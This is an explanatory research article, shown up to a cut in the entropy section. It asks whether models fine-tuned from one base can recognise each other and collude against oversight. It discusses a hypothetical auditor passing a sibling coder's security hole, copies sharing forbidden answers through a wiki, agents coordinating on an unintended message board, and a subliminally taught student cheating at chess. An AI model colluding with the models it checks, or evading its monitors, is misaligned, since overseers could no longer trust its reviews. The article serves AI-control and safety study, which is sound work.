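# Self-recognition and collusion among differently fine-tuned descendants of one base model

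## What would collusion among fine-tuned siblings involve?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it behaves. Setting those numbers from scratch can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A company that wants several models can avoid most of that work by adapting one general model to each job, and the resulting models are siblings. Few experiments have tested directly whether siblings can recognise one another, favour one another's work or coordinate against the people who run them. Most of the relevant studies used identical copies of one model, or models with no common origin, so we can only infer how their findings apply to siblings.

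Suppose a firm fine-tunes one model into three specialists. A coder writes the firm's software, an auditor reads the code and decides whether it may ship, and a negotiator bargains with suppliers. The coder submits a program with a security hole, and the auditor approves it. Why might the auditor have done that?

The dullest explanation is that the auditor missed the hole, perhaps for the same reason that the coder made it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two models will accept the same false claim when each judges it alone. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of joint acceptance is

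p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept a fifth of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 4% of claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the overlap rises to almost 10%. Gorbett and colleagues found this correlation on average within model families when they read verdicts off the models' internal activity, compared with 0.26 across families. Their families can include models of several sizes, which cannot descend from one set of weights, so the figure is only a rough guide to siblings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a closer case, comparing a Llama model that handles images with the text-only model it builds on. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong options would match a third of the time.

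Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that breaks the rules or roles their operators set. The auditor would be colluding if it had instructions to block unsafe code, saw the hole, and let the program through to help the coder or to serve a goal they shared. Shared error involves no cooperation. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better output from others, need not involve any either, because an auditor might just favor code that reads like its own.

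People disagree about what counts as collusion. A 2026 essay, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, argues that no neutral definition is available, because developers train models to work together on large coding jobs and object only when they dislike the result. One reader replied that the dictionary defines collusion by its secrecy. That test doesn't fit an incident from the same year, in which OpenAI agents organised themselves through a message board that their developers never intended. Investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be hiding from humans, but commentators still called it collusion. Defining collusion as cooperation that breaks an operator's rules or the roles it has assigned would cover the incident and exclude ordinary teamwork, but the definition can't be applied when the operator has set neither.

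### From one base model to three specialists

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computing power. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of information and habits of expression but has not yet been trained for any role.

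Fine-tuning is further training that changes those weights, usually with much less data. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which for the coder might be programs by good engineers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, such as the share of tests its program passes, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The firm might use all three on each specialist, scoring the auditor on the real bugs it finds and the negotiator on the prices it gets.

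A prompt, by contrast, is text that the model reads before it answers, such as an instruction to act as a security reviewer, and it doesn't change the weights. If θ is a model's full list of weights and x is the text it is given, the model's behaviour is a probability distribution over answers, p(answer | x, θ). Copies are separate runs with the same θ, so a firm that prompts copies for different jobs varies only x. The firm's fine-tuned coder and auditor have different weights, θ₀ + Δ(coder) and θ₀ + Δ(auditor), where θ₀ is the base model's weights and each Δ is the change made by fine-tuning. Unrelated models start from different θ₀. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can also create models that are related through their training data but don't descend from the same base weights.

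### Senses in which two models are "the same"

Two running models can have more in common than ancestry. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (Hebbar, 2024) separates several senses of sameness that people tend to confuse, and cites collusion as a main reason to distinguish them. The table applies these senses to copies, siblings and unrelated models.

| What two models might share | Copies | Siblings | Unrelated models |
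|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact weights | Yes | No | No |
| Context (the text a model is working from) | If the operator gives both the same text | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) | If their contexts begin with the same text | No | No |
| Memory, such as a common file of notes | If the operator gives both access | On the same condition | On the same condition |
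| Reward | If training scores them jointly | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Role in training | Yes, unless the prompts mark out separate roles | Usually not, if they are specialists | Possibly: two firms may each train an auditor |

For an auditor, it matters whether a reviewing model shares only the text with the model that wrote the code, or also its activations. When a model writes a program and reviews it later in the same conversation, the review draws on the activations from when it wrote the code. Placing a new instruction at the top of the review breaks this link, even though the weights are identical. Siblings never have the link, because their different weights compute different activations from the same text.

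Training can reward models jointly or separately, regardless of their ancestry. Hebbar describes a single model that plays red, blue and green in a game, with a separate score for each colour. The three players share all their weights, but training gives red no direct reason to help green. In another of the examples, Claude and GPT take turns answering and training scores them as one player, so two models from rival companies have a joint interest. The firm could unintentionally create either situation among its specialists. If it scored the coder and the auditor together on how fast software ships, it would reward the auditor for being lenient.

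Training one model for different roles blurs the line between copies and siblings. A single model might learn to write code under one sort of prompt and to criticise code under another, with different rewards for each. If it can tell the prompts apart, it may behave differently enough in the two roles that it makes sense to treat them as two agents. Hebbar is unsure how much weight to give this distinction.

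All of these senses describe how people built and connected the models. A reader of Hebbar's post added one based on conduct: whether an AI treats the other as itself, insofar as it considers the matter at all, and cooperates accordingly. The answer need not depend on the weights. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI's identity can coherently be drawn around the single running instance, the model or the persona (the character the model presents), and reports that different models tend towards different choices. The auditor and the coder would be separate if the boundary were drawn around exact weights, and probably also if it were drawn around persona. They would count as one only if it were drawn around the base model. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit makes a similar point with a grove of aspens whose many trunks share one set of genes. It is not obvious whether a clone planted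 elsewhere belongs to the grove.

### Meeting without talking

Suppose the coder and the auditor did have a reason to cooperate but no way to discuss it. They would still have to coordinate on details such as which flaws to let through, or when. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the human version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He told people they had to meet somebody in New York City with no prior arrangement and no way to communicate, and that the other person faced the same puzzle. More than half of his informal sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Nearly all chose noon when he also asked them to guess the hour.

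A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that parties who cannot communicate each choose because they expect the others to choose it. An option is salient when it stands out, which depends partly on how unusual it is. When Schelling asked people to pick a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads each chose a different one.

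What stands out also depends on "who the people are", as Schelling put it. His respondents were largely Yale students, and he explained to Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, why the station had seemed obvious to them. Men and women in New England mostly attended separate colleges, couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. When he asked students the same question decades later, they almost never gave that answer. Specialist training can also change what stands out. Schelling noted that two mathematicians lost in an irregularly shaped area might think of meeting at its centre of gravity, but two ordinary people would not. A mathematician paired with a lawyer therefore could not rely on that meeting point. Likewise, training one sibling as an auditor could make options stand out to it that a sibling trained as a negotiator would never consider.

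Schelling's respondents were reasoning about each other, but models may not need to. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested identical copies of a model in a quiz where each copy held only some of the answers and the rules forbade sharing them. All the copies could write to a wiki, but it had no search or list of pages, so one copy could find another's note only by choosing the same page title. The prompt said that "anyone taking this quiz" could edit the wiki but never mentioned that the other players were copies. Averaged over five models, copies still found and used a forbidden answer in 17% of their chances when two were playing, and in 56% when 128 were. Copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, took about half their titles directly from the question's wording.

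Tan and colleagues attribute these meetings to default salience, meaning whatever stands out to a copy from its prompt and weights before it has seen what any other copy did. They do not distinguish between a copy that picks the first title that comes up and one that works out what others would pick. Either way, the copies did not need to identify their partners. Whether siblings still share enough defaults to meet this way depends on their agreement rate, the probability that two of them give the same answer when choosing independently.

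### Why AI control is concerned with this

AI control is the design of safeguards meant to work even if the models they constrain try to defeat them. One common safeguard is to have a second model check the first one's work, but this does little good if the checker cooperates with the model it checks. Both may come from one source, since a firm's most capable model is often the best available reviewer of that model's output. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal for governing AI agents, suggests requiring the overseer to run on a different model. That would reduce the risk of collusion and self-preference but do less about honest mistakes. In the main comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.

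### What collusion requires

To collude with the coder by passing its bad work, the auditor needs a partner, a way of cooperating that both choose, a motive and an opportunity.

The auditor may identify its partner by self-recognition, the ability to tell its own output from that of others (the term implies no concept of a self), if that ability extends to a sibling's output. It may also read the coder's name in the file. It may not need to identify a partner at all, because an auditor disposed to pass a certain kind of flaw, whoever wrote it, would help any coder disposed to produce that flaw. In the wiki experiment, copies cooperated with players whom nobody had identified to them.

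Making the same choice without communicating is a Schelling problem. It is easy when one option stands out clearly from the rest, and harder when the auditor has to match one exact, arbitrary signal among thousands.

A model's motive is whatever in its training makes it favour the forbidden outcome, and the term implies nothing about feelings. Recognising a sibling does not give a model such a motive. An auditor that recognised its sibling's code could use that knowledge to look harder where their shared base model tends to make mistakes, and it would probably do so if its training had rewarded finding real bugs. Possible reasons for siblings to cooperate, such as having similar goals or expecting each other to reason alike, need separate argument.

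The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that models' willingness to collude can vary separately from their ability to make the same choice. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when a rule forbade sharing. Without the rule, they settled on one page title and used each other's answers in 55% of chances, so they were able to coordinate and the rule was enough to stop them. Four sizes of Qwen3 differed more in their willingness to post answers than in their ability to choose the same title. The share of rounds in which copies posted an answer they held ranged from under 7% to over 90%, while the chance that a reader's title matched a written one ranged only from 0.14 to 0.34. Posting is an imperfect sign of motive, though, since a copy may post because it follows instructions badly.

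The operator mostly controls whether the models have an opportunity to collude. The auditor has one if its verdict is final, and much less of one if a person or an unrelated model reads the same code afterwards. The negotiator never sees the code, so it couldn't help the coder even if they shared every disposition. It might, however, negotiate against a sibling if a supplier had built its own negotiator from the same base model.

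Distinguishing the requirements for collusion also helps in choosing a remedy. The essay on collusion as unwelcome cooperation recommends studying propensity separately from capability. It argues that very simple measures could have stopped the OpenAI agents, which were strongly inclined to cooperate but used unsophisticated methods. A model that was highly skilled at silent coordination but not inclined to use it would require different precautions.

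Common ancestry could affect several of these requirements at once, which makes siblings a distinct problem. Hebbar gives two reasons to expect trouble from a shared training history: the models might have similar misaligned goals, which would give them a motive to collude, and similar internal concepts, which would make it easier to find a common signal. The post has no experiment to support either reason. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as the parties' capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles diverge, and he lists auditors and specialists among the kinds of diversity that help. Hebbar's and Drexler's arguments both apply to the firm's coder and auditor, which have different jobs and rewards but learned most of what they know in the same pretraining run. Which argument matters more depends on how much of the base model survives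 fine-tuning.

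## What do two fine-tunes of one base model still share?

Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, but many developers use a cheaper method that limits what can change. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Low-rank adaptation, the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves an original matrix W₀ untouched and trains a correction to add to it:

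W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank, which the developer chooses. Training adjusts only r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers, according to the general formula in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026). At rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as in W₀.

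Multiplying B by A produces a full grid, so every entry of W can change, not just 0.8% of them. The rank limits how varied these changes can be. A compares the incoming list with sixteen patterns, and B adds sixteen other patterns to the output in proportion to the matches. An input that matches none of A's patterns produces exactly the same output as in the base model, and 4,080 of the 4,096 independent directions in the input space match none of them.

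If the firm gives its coder and its auditor one such adapter each, the two corrections together have a rank of at most 32, so the siblings' versions of this matrix treat at least 4,064 input directions identically. The models are less alike than this figure suggests, because training selects the patterns for their effect on the answers, and a change in an early layer alters what every later layer receives. The bound does not hold if the firm fine-tunes all the weights.

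### Small updates with wide effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on a narrow task, writing insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It suggests that the size of a fine-tune's training set or adapter is not a reliable measure of how much the model's behavior has changed.

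A small update can have such broad effects by acting like a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards some trait when added to its activations (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). Adding the same vector can make a model talk like a pirate whether it is discussing rivers or itself. Even a rank-1 adapter can encode such a vector. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models a new favourite animal using adapters of rank below 64, and the strongest single direction in the adapter alone reproduced most of the change.

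The base model may also partly determine where emergent misalignment appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly in direction with those on the unrelated evaluation prompts. Some questions were affected more than others, and activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict which ones the models would answer badly afterward. The study followed individual models through training and did not compare siblings. But if the base model does have this influence, two siblings that learn from similarly flawed examples may well fail on the same questions, even if one writes code and the other negotiates.

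### Ancestry in the weights

Anyone who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether they are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that relies on the arbitrary order of units within a layer. Shuffling the units and rearranging their connections to match doesn't change what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models trained from separate random weights. But fine-tuning adjusts units without moving them, so two descendants of one model should still have similar units in the same positions. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the units' original order.

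Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. Of these pairs, 69 had a common ancestor. Some were siblings in the sense used here, such as the chat model Vicuna 1.5 and the programming model Code Llama, which both descend from Llama 2. The test identified all 69. Its p-values, the probability of a match this close arising by chance between unrelated models, were too small for a computer to store in the usual format.

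For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an analyst who requires a p-value below one in a million will wrongly link an unrelated pair about once in a million tries. This is mathematically guaranteed if the training method treats all the units in a layer alike. There is no such guarantee for the rate of missed relatives. It was zero in this sample, but the 69 pairs overlap heavily because they come from so few models.

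Shared ancestry also remains detectable after a great deal of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test still linked the two models easily. It did not link two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starting weights, so it was detecting descent and not just similar training.

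Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. Code Llama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models with no common origin did. A better way of comparing outputs might succeed. But when the auditor reads the coder's program, it sees neither the coder's weights nor its probabilities, so it may miss a relationship that is obvious to an analyst.

### Subliminal learning

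Text can carry traces of a model's weights that a human reader wouldn't notice. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model, prompted to be fond of owls, writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences comes to prefer owls too, although the data never mention them. The preference passed when teacher and student derived from the same base, but not when their bases differed, as when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

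Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for this. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher move a small distance Δ from there. On any text, its output now differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The two models' movements then have the product

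Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student never moves against the teacher's direction, and it normally moves partly along it, whatever the text is about. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so nothing fixes the sign. The argument covers one small step and does not establish that a liking for owls will show up in conversation.

Later experiments showed that a common starting point helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how much likelier the students became to name that animal. The table gives their results for teacher-student pairs with different amounts of shared history.

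| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians exclude every run in which the student failed to beat the controls, which inflates the weaker rows most. For siblings, the important drop is from the first row to the second. The models in the second row started from identical random weights and trained on the same data, but training on it in a different order removed most of the effect. Sharing a single pretraining run made transfer strong, and siblings share one.

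The advantage of a common base depended on how the student learned. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, pairs from the same model did not consistently do better than other pairs. A common base therefore mattered most when the student learned only from the teacher's text.

The frequency with which a teacher uses each number can be enough to pass on part of its preference. Tang and colleagues kept only these frequencies and drew new sequences at random from them. In Pythia models, the new sequences still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another model family, they passed on at most 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must have mattered more there.

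The link between owls and particular numbers may also be an arbitrary feature of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as the starting point for both teacher and student. Preferences then passed from teacher to student 1.9 times as strongly as without the noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as strongly in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as cats and nine lives. The result suggests that models with a common start share many arbitrary quirks as well as knowledge, though it doesn't rule out a role for meaning.

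In most of these experiments, the models are more closely related than the coder and the auditor would be, because the student usually starts as a copy of the unmodified teacher. Blank and colleagues ran a small test on models that had already been trained differently. For each of ten traits, they found the steering vector that produced the trait in a given model, then checked whether steering the model with its own vector helped it predict text that another model had written under the influence of the same trait. Between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which are unrelated, steering did not help reliably, and OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Between the instruction-following and reasoning versions of OLMo-3-7B, which share a base model, steering helped in every setting. Evidently, the two versions' internal directions were still aligned well enough for this after different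 training. The test covered only one such pair, though, and both models are general assistants with less specialised training than an auditor might receive.

Skills can pass between models in the same way as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to over 95%. They then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, removed anything related to counting or spelling, and trained the original model on what was left. This student's accuracy at counting letters rose to between 44.1% and 59.8%, depending on which layers the adapters covered. A control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, gained nothing from the specialist's answers, although direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%. In another experiment, researchers steered a model to cheat at chess,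 then trained a student on the model's number sequences and probabilities. The student then tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, up from 10.9% before training.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a model with 160 million weights, while the others used models with billions. The effect may therefore depend a good deal on which method the firm used to fine-tune its specialists.

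The student picks up its preference through training, which adjusts its weights over thousands of examples, and not through coordination at run time. An auditor's weights don't change when it reads one of the coder's programs, and the experiments give no reason to think that it would notice the traces, let alone act on them. The experiments do show that models with the same base have compatible internals, in the sense that training one on another's output can move it in a similar direction. This would become a practical problem if the firm trained its auditor on the coder's programs. The auditor might then pick up the coder's bad habits, even if someone had removed every flawed program from the training set.

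### Where specialist training stops

In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly than anyone intended. Training that developers meant to have broad effects can also fail to have them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for a research team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

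In Nief's experiments, a learned preference depended largely on the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) that had been present throughout training. With that prompt in place, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Removing the prompt but keeping the adapter lowered the rate to 12.9%, close to the 8.9% of the model without its adapter. A liking for wolves is much slighter than a professional character, and a character trained thoroughly in varied situations might hold up better.

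If specialist training often behaves like this, siblings could differ on the tasks they trained for but behave alike on others. The auditor might be strict and the coder obliging on the kinds of request they trained on. If both received something unfamiliar, such as a message from an unknown agent proposing a trade of favours, their specialist training may not apply, and both might respond roughly as their common ancestor would have. This is an inference, because Lindsey is describing one company's experience with Claude and nobody in these studies measured siblings on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The wide effects of emergent misalignment are a reason not to treat it as a rule, since a specialist's training could also change its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and make the siblings differ there.

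How similar the models would be outside their specialized tasks also depends on where their training diverged. A firm may build its specialists from a chat model that has already learned to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Those specialists share that training as well as pretraining, and some of what they share could be useful, such as a tendency to avoid breaking rules. Specialists built directly from the base model would lack this training unless the firm gave it to each of them separately.

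This possibility matters for testing. A firm that compared its coder and auditor only on code and reviews would be testing them on the tasks where training had made them differ most. An attempt by one model to enlist the other would probably not look like an ordinary review, so the firm would learn more by also giving both models the same unfamiliar requests and measuring how often their responses agree.

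## Can a model recognise its own text, or a sibling's?

When the auditor opens one of the coder's programs, the text is its only evidence of who wrote it. Researchers have mostly studied an easier case, a model reading its own output. Models tend to do badly when asked directly whether they wrote a passage. Yet large chat models process their own writing differently from other models' writing, even when they can't report whose it is.

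### Asking the model outright

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used two tests that later studies have often repeated. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. In the pairwise test, a model received its own summary and one by another model or a person, and had to pick its own. In the individual test, it received a single summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. Models often favour an option for its position, so the researchers asked every pairwise question twice, swapping the order, and averaged the model's confidence. Swapping the order reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices and 89% of Llama 2's.

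All three models scored above 50% overall, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. Human summaries were the easiest to rule out, but Llama 2 couldn't tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it was. After fine-tuning on pairs from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, so the text must already have contained cues that the models weren't using.

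Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with a test modelled on the security questions that services use to identify customers. Each of ten models wrote questions meant to draw out answers it could later recognise as its own, such as a request to invent an entity with three unique powers. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each then saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own.

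When asked to pick out its own answer, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Both would have scored well if they had recognised their own text. The ten models' choices followed roughly the same ranking, which stayed much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the models picking the best answer, whoever wrote it. On a few questions, a model did identify its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because it had opened with a stock phrase, refused to answer or used unusual formatting.

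Ten newer models did no better when Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested them on single texts in *Know Thyself?*. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right just over 10% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

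Nine of the ten models always named their own family correctly when Bai and colleagues asked who they were. But in their written reasoning, some of them tended to associate good prose with GPT and Claude, whoever had produced it. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake entry on the list because it believed no such model had been released yet.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers test the models. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) compared several test designs on up to 21 models. Models scored higher when shown a pair of texts than when shown a single text. They also scored higher when the text appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own earlier reply, and their scores differed between summaries, conversation, safety questions and code.

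Text quality was the main confound. A model that always picks the better text as its own will seem to recognise itself against weaker models and fail against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues found this pattern when they compared recognition scores with the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. They also used nearly the same prompt to ask the models which of two texts was better. These preferences accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition scores, depending on the subject.

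Models may still have some ability to recognise their own text after accounting for differences in quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would distinguish its own text from that of another model with an equal rating. When both texts appeared in the user's message, the estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly so for 17. This evidence is only suggestive, because models with equal ratings can still write answers of unequal quality, and few of the comparisons involved closely matched models.

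The auditor would be reading code, where surface features can be even more misleading. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested five models on short Python programs. When models judged one program at a time, they were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rate on its own programs and its success rate on others'. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, however often a model claimed a program as its own. The models scored between 49% and 58%.

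When a model had to pick its own program from a pair, its score depended largely on whose program was longer. GPT-5 picked correctly 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, which wrote shorter programs and seldom included a docstring (a note explaining what the code does). Always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%. DeepSeek-V3 wrote tersely and usually picked the other model's program as its own. Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out comments and docstrings and replaced local variable names with generic ones. GPT-5's score fell to 45.2%, although a simple classifier trained on the stripped programs could still identify GPT-5's programs 93.9% of the time.

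GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the judges, comes from the same developer as GPT-5. The paper calls the two models siblings but does not establish that they share a base model. Given a program by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with both names, GPT-5.3-Codex identified Gemini's program 76.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for choosing by length. Familiarity with GPT-5's style might have helped, but the judge also relied on surface features, since its score fell to 57.8% on the stripped code. When told that one of two programs was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by a Gemini model, it correctly identified Claude's only 7.8% of the time, so it could evidently tell the styles apart but swapped the names.

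A model's activations may also contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers that identify a model's own text from its activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar gap when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. In six open models and their base versions, simple classifiers applied to the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them backwards. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made the answers less accurate on average. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own short German chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own.

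Laubrock could change this by adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning set. The addition improved a model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. An auditor's specialist training could therefore affect what the auditor reports about authorship, even if it doesn't change what the auditor can detect.

### Recognising a family

The auditor's task differs slightly from recognising its own text, because the coder is another model. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) call the ability to infer a conversation partner's identity and characteristics "interlocutor awareness". They showed nine models from five families one another's answers on subjects from mathematics to politics, and asked which family had written each answer. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model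 misses a family's texts or attributes other texts to that family.

Models scored highest when identifying text from their own families. On mathematics, the GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for GPT text and no more than 0.04 for any other family's. Claude models scored 0.34 for Claude text and 0.27 for GPT text.

A judge's habit of naming its own family could produce much of this. Suppose the nine models, two of them GPTs, supplied equal numbers of answers. A judge that always answered "GPT" would catch every GPT text but be right only two times in nine, for an F1 of 4/11, or 0.36. Mistral had only one model in the test, so always answering "Mistral" would score 0.20. Mistral's actual scores were 0.21 on mathematics, 0.19 on summaries and 0.16 on politics.

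The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, are siblings in the strict sense, since DeepSeek fine-tuned both from one base model. On those three subjects, they scored only 0.13 to 0.18 at identifying their own family's text and did better at identifying GPT's. These averages combine each model's verdicts on its own text and on its sibling's, so we can't tell from them whether either model could recognise the other's text. They also give no sign that a shared base model made the task easy.

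Once a model has its partner's identity, it can use that information. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, one model explained mathematics problems to a second, which then solved them. Telling the explainer which model it was helping improved the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%. An auditor that finds the coder's name in a file could likewise adapt to the coder.

The best current models have become very good at identifying which developer's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, then asked five models to name each text's author without a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. GPT-6.1 Sol did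 so for 59%.

The Claude models identified GPT and Gemini texts about as reliably as Claude texts, so this skill is closer to literary expertise than to self-recognition. The strong judges typically named an older model from the right developer, and Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The strong judges also went by style rather than descent. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, which fits reports that the developers of those models had trained on Claude's outputs.

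If the firm had built its specialists from a well-known chat model, a capable auditor might therefore recognise that model's style in the coder's prose. But Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models writing ordinary prose. Specialist training might disguise the style, and code may show less of it.

Tests with trained classifiers suggest that related models are harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier reached 97.1% accuracy on texts from five developers' models, but 59.8% on texts from four sizes of one Qwen model, where chance would be 25%. A classifier in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) could infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning data from its generated text alone, although all the models shared one base. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models were much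 easier to distinguish from their base than from versions with a slightly weaker or stronger adapter. An outside classifier could therefore probably learn to distinguish the coder's writing from the auditor's, but this doesn't mean that the auditor could do so itself.

### A response that nobody asked for

A model can respond to a text in ways that it never reports. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model gives each possible token v a probability p(v), its entropy is

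H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion weights, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which means that one token had nearly all the probability at most positions. Its median on ordinary web text was 1.74 nats, about the same as for six equally likely tokens.

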